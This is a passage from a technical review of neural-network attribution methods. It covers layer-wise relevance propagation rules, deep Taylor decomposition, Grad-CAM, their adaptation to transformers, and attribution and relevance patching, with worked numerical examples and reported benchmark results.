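LRP-0 divides by zⱼ, which can be close to zero when large contributions cancel. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and its inputs contribute 10 and −9.99. Then zⱼ is 0.01, and the inputs get 1,000 and −999. The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1 the two inputs get about 90.9 and −90.8. The explosion is smaller, but the messages now add up to only 0.09, so the other 91% of the neuron's relevance is lost. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that the stabiliser absorbs relevance, and that a very large ε absorbs all of it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which explains networks trained on a small chaotic system, uses this absorption to damp neurons with small inputs and get smoother scores. It sets ε to a fairly large 0.1 at every layer.

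The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Writing w⁺ for a weight with negative values set to zero,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

where the sum in the denominator includes the bias, treated as the weight of an input that always equals 1. For a ReLU that is on, zⱼ is positive and the extra term can only make the denominator larger, so near-cancellation does less harm. At γ = 0 this is LRP-0.

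The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻ ) · Rⱼ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the contributions, α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0. A neuron passes α times its relevance to the inputs that excite it and subtracts β times its relevance from the inputs that inhibit it. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) describes the heatmaps produced with α = 2 and β = 1 as sharp and "nice-looking".

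Papers write this rule in two ways. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, so the setting that later papers call β = 1 is β = −1 in theirs. They use α = β = ½ to illustrate conservation. For the linear classifier with contributions 5 and −3, that setting gives both inputs a relevance of +1, even though one contributes negatively. Their meaningless example has the same fault. The later convention excludes this setting because it restricts β to values of at least 0.

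Setting α = 1 and β = 0 drops the negative contributions altogether. This is the z-plus rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ

Excitation Backprop, published separately, uses the same formula. The gamma rule approaches this formula as γ grows, as *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) also notes.

On the example network, z-plus sends the whole relevance of 2 to h₁, because h₂ has a negative weight. Then h₁ splits it in the ratio 1 : 2, which gives 0.67 for x₁ and 1.33 for x₂. The sum is still 2, but x₁ has changed from evidence against the class to evidence for it. The gamma rule lies between the two results:

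| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | −2.67 | 4.67 | 2 |
| LRP-0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | −0.30 | 2.30 | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2 |
| Z-plus | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

(The first row needs a special case. Nothing inhibits h₁, so the alpha-beta formula would double its relevance and break conservation. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0 for that neuron.)

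Every row satisfies Bach and colleagues' conservation constraint, so conservation can't settle whether x₁ helped or hurt. With the gamma rule, the answer depends on whether γ is above or below 0.5. Occlusion doesn't settle it either, because setting x₁ to zero lowers h₁ and h₂ by 1 each and leaves S at 2, which gives x₁ a score of 0. Under z-plus, no input can receive negative relevance for a class with a positive score, so the absence of negative relevance in a z-plus heatmap doesn't show that no input counted against the class.

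### Rules for the input layer

The z-plus rule needs activations that are never negative. ReLU outputs satisfy this, but input values may not, since preprocessing often shifts pixels so that their average is zero. Montavon and colleagues list two replacements for the first layer. For pixels with a lowest possible value l and a highest possible value h, the share is

(xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σᵢ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻)

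The numerator equals w(x − l) for a positive weight and w(x − h) for a negative one, so the rule compares each pixel with the end of the range that would give the neuron the lowest input. This partly solves the problem of the black ball on a white background, which gradient × input can never highlight. If black is 0, white is 1 and the weight is −2, the numerator is 2 for a black pixel and 0 for a white one, so black pixels get credit wherever the network responds to darkness.

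For inputs that can take any real value, the share is wᵢⱼ² / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ², which depends only on the weights. In the example network, using z-plus at the output and this rule in the layer below gives both inputs a relevance of 1, although x₂ is twice as large as x₁.

### Mixing the rules

Most applications use different rules in different layers, because each rule has a weakness that matters more in some places than in others.

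LRP-0 shares the gradient noise that SmoothGrad was designed to average out. Samek, Montavon and colleagues note in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) that the number of jumps in a ReLU network's gradient can grow exponentially with depth. LRP rules that favour positive contributions give smoother results and need only one backward pass. But they discard evidence against the class, and some lose information about the network's upper layers when used in every layer.

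In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues therefore recommend the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers and the epsilon rule or LRP-0 for others. If we similarly mix rules in the example network, using LRP-0 at the output and z-plus below it, h₁ gets a relevance of 3 and h₂ gets −1. The −1 then goes entirely to x₁, where it cancels the +1 from h₁, so the inputs' relevances are (0, 2). This preserves the negative evidence at the output, which would be lost if we used z-plus throughout.

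Advice on which rule to use has changed over time and depends on the network. In 2017 Montavon and colleagues recommended z-plus as the default in the hidden layers, with the special input rules, and α = 2, β = 1 if the heatmaps were too diffuse or had to show negative relevance. They reported that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. They also advised against using many fully connected layers, where LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons.

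If none of the default rules gives satisfactory heatmaps, one suggestion is to try more rules and keep the one that does best at pixel-flipping, a test that removes the pixels with the highest relevance and measures how fast the class score falls. A good pixel-flipping result is weak evidence for a rule chosen this way, because the rule was selected for doing well on that test.

### Biases, pooling and normalisation

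*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes LRP as passing all relevance to the layer below "without loss". For most networks this is only approximately true, because neurons have biases. If a neuron has input contributions of 1 and 2 and a bias of 3, the value entering its ReLU is 6. When the neuron's relevance is also 6, LRP-0 gives the inputs 1 and 2, and the remaining 3 stays with the bias. A negative bias adds relevance instead.

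One can accept the relevance lost to the bias, or redistribute it among the inputs, as Bach and colleagues suggest. An equal split gives 2.5 and 3.5 in the example and restores the total, but it credits the inputs with something they didn't cause. Montavon and colleagues print z-plus code that sets the bias to zero in the denominator, so the inputs take over its share in proportion to their contributions. They also advise keeping biases at zero or below during training, which isn't possible for a network that someone else has already trained.

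Biases can also leave an input with no relevance. In the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU is off and the output comes entirely from the bias, so LRP-0 assigns x zero, as gradient × input does. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) instead propagates differences from a reference input. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) explains that the bias cancels in the difference. With a reference of x = 0, DeepLIFT assigns x the full output of 1.

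Batch normalisation also adds a constant. In a trained network it multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another:

y = g · (z − μ)/σ + s

The normalisation step uses a mean μ and standard deviation σ computed from the training data, and a scale g and shift s learned during training. Because the step is linear, it can be merged with the layer before it by using the weights w′ = gw/σ and the bias b′ = g(b − μ)/σ + s. The network's outputs stay the same, and LRP has one fewer layer to pass through. Merging doesn't change the heatmap under LRP-0, but it can under other rules. For example, suppose x₁ = x₂ = 1, so that z = x₁ − 2x₂ = −1, and normalisation adds 3 to give 2. After merging, z-plus sends all the relevance to x₁. Without merging, the normalisation step's only input is −1, so there is no positive contribution for z-plus to send relevance to.

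For the local normalisation layers of older networks, Bach and colleagues proposed passing relevance through unchanged. For max pooling, they send all relevance to the largest activation in each neighbourhood, and a later rule for trained agents extends this to other layers. Montavon and colleagues instead recommend dividing relevance at max-pooling layers in proportion to the activations, so that the heatmap doesn't change abruptly when a different activation becomes the largest.

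### Deep Taylor decomposition

Many different rules conserve relevance, so choosing a particular one needs a justification. The main justification proposed is deep Taylor decomposition, from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015).

It builds on the ordinary Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope there. Choose a root point x̃, an input where the score is zero. To first order, the score at x is then

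f(x) ≈ Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

and each term serves as the relevance of one input. For a whole network, a good root point is hard to find. The nearest one may be an image that looks identical to the original, in which case the differences xᵢ − x̃ᵢ are tiny and tell a person nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time, where roots are easy to compute.

If a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a positive constant, relevance behaves like a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights. A root can then be found by shrinking the inputs that excite the neuron until its output just reaches zero. In the example network, h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) at the input (1, 2). Only x₁ excites h₂, and the output reaches zero when x₁ falls to 0.5, so the root is (0.5, 2). Multiplying the slopes 2 and −0.5 by the differences 0.5 and 0 gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Choosing the root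 this way gives the z-plus rule, and searching in other directions gives the input-layer rules. The derivation needs biases of zero or below, because a neuron with a positive bias may stay active even when all the inputs that excite it are zero.

This step can be repeated one layer down only if the relevance there is also an activation times a constant. Montavon and colleagues argue that the factor is approximately constant because it depends on the activation only through two nested sums. Their argument makes the approximation plausible but doesn't bound its error.

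One advantage of the resulting heatmaps over gradients is that they change smoothly as the input changes. Montavon and colleagues demonstrate this with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. Gradient × input gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.9) and (0, 1) at (0.9, 1), although the two inputs are nearly the same. Z-plus gives (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). But it gives the smaller number almost half the credit, even though small changes to that number don't affect the output.

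Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, raise more basic objections to the theory, which leaves the choice of root points to the user. If the root points do not change when the input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to gradient × input, a much simpler method. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points do change with the input, a suitable choice of them can produce any heatmap. Like conservation, the theory then constrains the heatmap too little to determine it, and it has no counterpart to the axioms that single out Shapley values.

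Sixt and Landgraf also found that the practical version breaks one of the theory's assumptions. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning that no ReLU switches on the way from the input to the root. The z-plus rule is applied without checking this, and in a small network they found many roots outside the region. Smooth activation functions cause a different problem, because the recursion introduces higher-order derivatives whose order grows with the number of layers.

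The final scores are also hard to interpret because, unlike Integrated Gradients scores, they don't compare the actual input with a single reference input. In the example network, the root for h₂ is (0.5, 2), but the root for h₁ is (0, 0), since both inputs excite it. The z-plus derivation yields only positive relevance, which amounts to assuming that the input contains no evidence against the class. Ancona and colleagues report that this assumption failed on the tasks they tested.

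Deep Taylor decomposition explains where the z-plus rule comes from and which networks the rule suits. It doesn't show that z-plus heatmaps are faithful, although researchers have cited it as a reason to trust them.

### Is LRP a gradient-based method?

With LRP-0 in a ReLU network, yes. With most other rules, LRP uses a backward pass but doesn't compute a derivative of the score.

Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule, with ε negligibly small, amounts to multiplying each input by a modified gradient. The modification concerns the activation function φ. Backpropagation multiplies by its slope φ′(z), and LRP multiplies by the ratio φ(z)/z. For a ReLU, both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so the two backward passes are identical. Epsilon-LRP therefore equals gradient × input under these conditions:

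- every activation function in the network is a ReLU;
- every layer uses LRP-0 or the epsilon rule with a negligible ε;
- the denominator includes the bias;
- the layers don't multiply activations together, as attention layers and some recurrent ones do.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same result and points out that gradient × input needs no stabiliser because it involves no division. Ordinary backpropagation can therefore produce the LRP-0 heatmap of a ReLU network without the error that ε introduces. A near-zero denominator is also less dangerous in such a network than the example with 10 and −9.99 suggests. A neuron's relevance under LRP-0 is proportional to its activation, so a neuron that is barely active normally has little relevance to pass down.

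With other activation functions, the methods give different results. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1, so its slope at z = 2 is only 0.07, but the ratio φ(z)/z is 0.48. This ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, so LRP still passes relevance through a saturated tanh unit where the gradient almost vanishes. With the sigmoid, the ratio becomes very large near z = 0, where the function equals about 0.5. At z = 0.01, the ratio is about 50 while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid and softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. They suspect that these large ratios are the cause, and conclude that epsilon-LRP counts as gradient-based only for certain activation functions.

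Whether LRP counts as a gradient-based method depends mostly on how authors define the term. Nielsen and colleagues put it among the propagation methods, which "do not strictly use gradients". Koenen and Wright reserve "gradient-based" for methods that use the standard gradient, which excludes LRP. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* treats LRP as a modified gradient in which another quantity replaces the derivative on each connection. Guided Backpropagation is also a modified gradient in this sense. Bach and colleagues point out that LRP doesn't require a differentiable model, and they applied it to a bag-of-words classifier with a discontinuous step.

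When a paper applies the epsilon rule to every layer of a ReLU network, LRP is nearly equivalent to gradient × input, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. The results also don't apply to LRP with the gamma or z-plus rule.

### How LRP differs from Grad-CAM

The most visible difference between LRP and Grad-CAM is resolution: LRP gives every pixel its own score, while a Grad-CAM map for VGG-16 has 14 by 14 cells. But LRP can also stop before it reaches the pixels. If LRP-0 stops at the last convolutional layer of a ReLU network, each activation's relevance is the activation times its gradient, and summing over the feature maps gives HiResCAM before any ReLU. At that layer, Grad-CAM differs from LRP-0 only because it averages the gradients and applies a final ReLU.

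LRP can keep negative values, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. Bach and colleagues found that the tails of aeroplanes consistently got negative scores with their bag-of-words classifier, while blue sky seemed to count in favour of "aeroplane". A standard Grad-CAM map could show the sky, but the tail would look the same as an irrelevant region. LRP also loses negative scores when it uses the z-plus rule, which counts only positive contributions.

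Because LRP conserves relevance, one can add up the scores over different regions and compare the totals. Samek and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside an object's bounding box for 20 kinds of object. For aeroplanes and sheep, most of the relevance lay on the object, while for chairs and sofas much more of it lay on the surroundings. One can also sum a Grad-CAM map over a region, but the sum isn't a part of the class score, because the map has lost its negative values and its scale. The LRP totals are only as meaningful as the propagation rule, since a different rule could move relevance from the chair to the room and still conserve the total.

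Grad-CAM is much easier to implement. It needs the activations of one layer and their gradients, and works with any differentiable layers above. LRP needs a rule for every type of layer. For a single layer, the z-plus rule takes four steps:

1. Run the layer forward with only its positive weights and no bias.
2. Divide the relevance of each output by the result.
3. Send these ratios back through the same positive weights.
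4. Multiply by the layer's input activations.

Deep learning libraries provide the forward and backward operations, and packages such as zennit and captum for PyTorch, iNNvestigate for Keras and innsight for R implement the common LRP rules. The user still has to choose among the rules and convert the network into a sequence of layers that the rules cover. Samek and colleagues report in their 2020 review that LRP did better at pixel-flipping on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and attribute this to VGG-16's simpler structure.

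Once it is set up, LRP is fast. In the same review, it produced 204 heatmaps per second for VGG-16, against 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 2.4 for occlusion, and each LRP heatmap took about three times as long as a forward pass. The benchmark didn't include Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM is just as fast to compute, so speed is little reason to choose LRP over it.

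## How were the methods adapted to transformers and language models?

Grad-CAM needs a final convolutional layer, and the older LRP rules assume that each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds them up. Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image classifiers, meet neither requirement.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small square patches in an image. Each token gets a list of numbers, which a series of blocks updates. Every block has an attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's list, so the list is a running total that continues through the whole network, called the residual stream.

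Attention gives token j a weighted average of the tokens' lists:

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ xᵢ

The formula leaves out a multiplication by fixed weights, which the ordinary LRP rules cover. The attention weights pᵢⱼ are a softmax over scores that measure how well tokens i and j match. These weights also depend on the input, so xᵢ enters the formula twice, once as content and once through its weight. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. This divisor changes with every input, whereas batch normalisation in a trained network divides by a constant.

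### Products and quotients

The product z = ab shows the problem. At a = 2 and b = 3, the derivative is 3 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b, so gradient × input gives each factor a score of 6. The scores total 12, twice the output. Neither score is wrong by itself, since setting either factor to zero would remove the whole 6, but they can't both be shares of a total of 6. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2025) proves more generally that if the gradient × input scores for each of two factors sum to that factor's value, counting biases as inputs, the scores for their product sum to exactly twice the product's value.

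One way to restore the total is to halve both scores, which gives 3 and 3. Another is to treat one factor as a constant. If a is fixed at 2, then z = 2b, so b gets 6 and a gets 0. Both results conserve the output, so conservation is again not enough to choose between them.

Gradient × input assigns too little total relevance when a layer divides one quantity by another. For a/b at a = 6 and b = 3, it gives 2 to a and −2 to b, so the total is 0 although the output is 2. LayerNorm has the same problem because doubling all of a token's numbers doubles both the numerator and the divisor. Ali, Schnake and colleagues prove in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) that only a fraction ε/(σ² + ε) of the total relevance remains after it passes back through LayerNorm, where σ² is the variance of the token's numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.00001, that is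 about 0.001%.

### Constant attention weights and constant divisors

Ali and colleagues' repair treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass. For one particular input, both steps then become ordinary linear layers, and LRP-0 applies. The rule for attention is

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

LayerNorm turns a token with only two numbers, 1 and 3, into −1 and 1, because their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1. If the second output is the target score, its gradient with respect to both inputs is zero (ignoring ε), because any two numbers normalise to −1 and 1 when the second is larger. Treating the standard deviation as a constant 1 makes the second output (x₂ − x₁)/2. Multiplying each input by its gradient then gives −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the score of 1.

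In code, the repair stops the gradient at those two places and then runs gradient × input as usual. This takes no longer than it did without the repair.

To test the method, Ali and colleagues started from a blank text and put the words back in order of relevance. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the probability of the correct class, averaged over the steps, was 0.908 with both rules. It was 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.713 for attention rollout (which combines the attention weights of all layers) and 0.664 for a random order. The LayerNorm rule alone got 0.907 and the attention rule alone 0.855, so nearly all of the improvement came from the normalisation. On longer film reviews the improvement was smaller, from 0.920 to 0.939 with both rules.

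Holding the attention weights constant leaves out how tokens influence where the model attends. If a question word makes the model attend to a name, the method gives the name all the credit and the question word none for directing the attention. How much this leaves out depends on the case. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), replacing a whole internal state with the one from another input kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. When the intervention instead changed the state along a learned direction, most of the effect outside the intended route went through the attention weights.

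### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance through the attention weights. Where attention multiplies weights and contents, their method uses the first repair for products and gives each factor half. The half that goes to the weights then passes back through the softmax to the matching scores q:

R(qᵢ) = qᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σₖ R(pₖ))

This is gradient × input for the softmax step. It assigns relevance to tokens for their effect on the attention weights, but it doesn't conserve the total relevance. For example, if two tokens have equal attention weights of ½, and each weight has a relevance of ½, both scores get a relevance of q · (½ − ½ · 1) = 0, so all of the relevance is lost.

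For LayerNorm and the activation functions in the MLP blocks, AttnLRP passes each output's relevance unchanged to the matching input. Earlier versions of LRP for transformers had no rule for those activation functions, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out, and used LRP rules only in the attention blocks.

Achtibat and colleagues report that their method, AttnLRP, gives more faithful attributions than earlier methods on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, and on vision transformers. Mehri and colleagues found a less consistent advantage. They covered parts of an image, starting with the most relevant, and measured how much the classifier's performance fell, so a higher score is better. Averaged over seven vision transformers, AttnLRP scored 44.9, an older method by Ali and colleagues 39.8, and a random order 25.4.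 But on one of the seven, DeiT3-H, the older method scored 56.3 and AttnLRP 40.7.

AttnLRP needs little enough compute to be used on large models. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to compute token relevance while a model is running, in an effort to reduce false statements by models that take both images and text.

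### Grad-CAM on image patches

A vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into 196 patch tokens, each a list of numbers. Many models add a class token, and the classifier uses only that token's final state. To apply Grad-CAM, one drops the class token and arranges the other 196 in a 14 by 14 grid, in the order of the patches. Each position in the lists then serves as a feature map, so the base-size model, with 768 numbers per token, has 768 maps. The remaining steps are the same as for a convolutional network.

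In a vision transformer, Grad-CAM has to use activations from before the last attention layer. After that layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the class token, so their gradients are all zero and the heatmap is blank. Even with earlier activations, a grid cell in the heatmap doesn't necessarily describe its own patch, because the preceding attention layers have mixed information between patches.

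The gradients also have to pass back through the attention and normalisation layers above the chosen layer. Mehri and colleagues repair them with a set of rules called LibraGrad:

- The attention weights and the divisor in LayerNorm count as constants, as in Ali and colleagues' method.
- Smooth activation functions such as GELU multiply their input by a gate between 0 and 1, and the gate counts as a constant.
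- Where two branches of an MLP multiply each other, each branch gets half of its gradient.

The forward pass stays the same, and any gradient-based method can use the repaired gradients. Besides Grad-CAM, Mehri and colleagues tried them on FullGrad+. Its predecessor FullGrad adds the gradient × bias terms of the whole network to gradient × input, so that the biases get their share of the score. FullGrad+ also adds gradient × activation at the input of every layer. Grad-CAM+ in the table likewise combines maps from several layers. The scores are from the same test as above, averaged over the same seven models:

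| Method | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| HiResCAM | 34.2 | 50.6 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 |

With ordinary gradients, HiResCAM did worse than a random order on three of the seven models. Its guarantee requires a single linear layer above the feature maps, which these models don't have.

Mehri and colleagues also removed individual rules from FullGrad+ on one model, EVA2-S. With all its rules, FullGrad+ scored 71.7. It still scored 71.6 without the activation rule, but only 49.9 without the LayerNorm rule, barely above the 48.0 for ordinary gradients, so normalisation was again the main source of trouble. Removing both the LayerNorm and attention rules gave 61.2, better than removing the LayerNorm rule alone, so the rules can't be judged one at a time.

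LibraGrad's theory is based on conservation, which means that the attributions sum to the model's target score, but conservation poorly explains how well the methods did in the test. FullGrad with LibraGrad conserves the target score exactly, yet FullGrad+, which doesn't, did best. FullGrad+ adds up a full set of attributions for every layer, so in a network with ten layers and no biases, the total would be ten times the target score. On EVA2-S, gradient × input with LibraGrad scored 64.1 in the test and FullGrad+ without its bias terms scored 71.5, so the sum over layers brought most of the remaining gain. Attributions from Ali and colleagues' method missed the target score by 216 on average, and those from plain gradient × input missed it by only 8.3, but plain gradient × input was much worse at finding the important patches.

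### From words to internal components

Many researchers want to know which parts of a model contribute to its output, as well as which words in the prompt matter, and a backward pass can score both. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped LRP partway through a translation model to score its attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation of AttnLRP's software library, describes the relevance of every neuron as a by-product of the method.

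These scores measure how much relevance reaches each component. Tracing how relevance flows from one component to another takes more computation, because each internal state becomes a separate target score. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) makes this practical by processing many targets in one backward pass and discarding those with little relevance.

Activation patching tests internal components directly. It runs a model on an original prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value on a second prompt, and measures how the output changes. For example, a language model should continue the prompt "Then, Anna and Tom went to the park. Anna gave a ball to" with "Tom". In the second prompt, Tom gives the ball, so the answer is "Anna". The output measure L is the score of "Tom" minus the score of "Anna". If replacing a component's activation makes L fall sharply, that component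 carries information about who gave the ball.

Each component needs its own run, which is slow for a model with many thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt and a′ is its activation on the second. Apart from the sign, this estimate is gradient × input with a′ as the reference input. It has the same weakness with saturation, because the estimate is zero wherever the gradient is zero, even if the real intervention would change L.

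### How good is the estimate?

For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a fairly weak relation between the estimates and the real effects, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which the paper takes as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. That doesn't follow, because the slope may just reflect the weak correlation. An R² of 0.27 is a correlation of 0.52, which gives the usual best-fitting line a slope of 0.52 even when the estimates and the real effects are equally large on average. The paper does show one connection where the estimate is clearly too large, because the effect levels off on the way from a to a′.

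Later results vary a lot between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studies robot controllers that turn camera images and instructions into movements. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the real effects was 0.089, which was not significant. The largest positive effect it predicted was for changing a direction in the instruction, but the real effect of that change was negative.

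Some of attribution patching's errors come from attention. When an attention weight is near zero, small changes in its matching score barely change it, so the gradient is also near zero. But a real intervention can raise the score enough to make the weight large. For a weight of 0.001, this takes an increase of about log(1/0.001), or 6.9. LayerNorm was also suspected of causing errors. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 Small to work without LayerNorm, and attribution patching did not become more accurate.

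There are several ways to reduce the error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature and requires one more computation with second derivatives. If L = a² and a changes from 1 to 3, the real effect is 8, the gradient estimate is 4, and the curvature term adds the other 4. For most functions, these two terms still leave some error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, so running the real intervention on a few components may be enough to correct most of it.

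Another version averages the gradient along a path, as in Integrated Gradients. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) used this version on a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to make choices for fictitious characters, such as which washing machine to buy. Some versions of the model could accurately state the preferences they had learned and others could not, although both chose well. They scored the parts of each model once while it chose and once while it described its preferences. The two sets of scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate versions and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means identical patterns. They also checked the scores with real interventions. But all 32 accurate versions were built on a late stage of one training run and all 32 inaccurate ones on an early stage, so longer training could also explain the difference.

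### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. In LRP, a component's relevance is its activation times a coefficient ρ, which the propagation rules determine. Relevance patching computes

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ρ

at the same cost as attribution patching. The tests used constant divisors in LayerNorm, constant gates in the activation functions and LRP-0 in the linear layers, and split relevance equally where a model multiplies two branches. They used no special rule for attention.

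Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Anna and Tom. These are the correlations with the real effects for four of their eight models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second:

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
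| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

Relevance patching's estimates correlated more strongly with the real effects in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The largest improvement, quoted in the abstract, was from 0.006 to 0.956. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, no correlation exceeded 0.63. Correlation also ignores scale, so a high correlation doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size.

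It is unclear why relevance patching works this well. The LRP rules guarantee conservation for a · ρ, but relevance patching multiplies ρ by a′ − a, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. In the GPT-2 models, ρ differs from an ordinary gradient only in how LayerNorm and the activation functions are treated. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small didn't help attribution patching, so the activation functions may account for more of the improvement, but these results don't separate the two effects.

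### Features inside language models

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. They then use attribution to find which features matter for an output.

Jafari and colleagues looked for the features that a small language model, Pythia-70M, uses to match verbs to singular and plural subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Relevance patching identified features about as well as Integrated Gradients with ten steps, using a fraction of the computation.

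A test from October 2026 was less encouraging. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) worked with sentences from film reviews and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from 116 features of GPT-2 Small whether a review was positive. They then explained the probes with Integrated Gradients, gradient × input and SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution over all orders of adding features. To measure the features' real effects, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how the score of "wonderful" changed relative to that of "awful".

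For a linear probe, where all three methods give the same result, the size of the attributions had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects. For a probe with a hidden layer, the correlation was 0.279 with SHAP and 0.278 with Integrated Gradients. The sign of the attributions didn't predict whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The correlations for direction were between −0.157 and −0.031, and none was significant. The three methods agreed with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 on the second probe, so agreement between methods didn't show that they had found the real effects.

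The result for direction is weaker than it looks. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean in the test sentences and its mean in the reference sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so this difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to random. The probe's weights alone predicted direction with a correlation of 0.410. When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared attributions and effects within single sentences, counting only active features, the correlations for direction were small: 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the other probe.

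Another problem is that the attributions explain a probe, while the interventions measure effects in GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of the probe would fail the test if GPT-2 used the features differently from the probe. Attribution patching avoids this problem because it differentiates the model's own output.

In a further experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, then checked whether the attributions identified the features that had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for additions but 0.520 for deletions, which is barely above chance.

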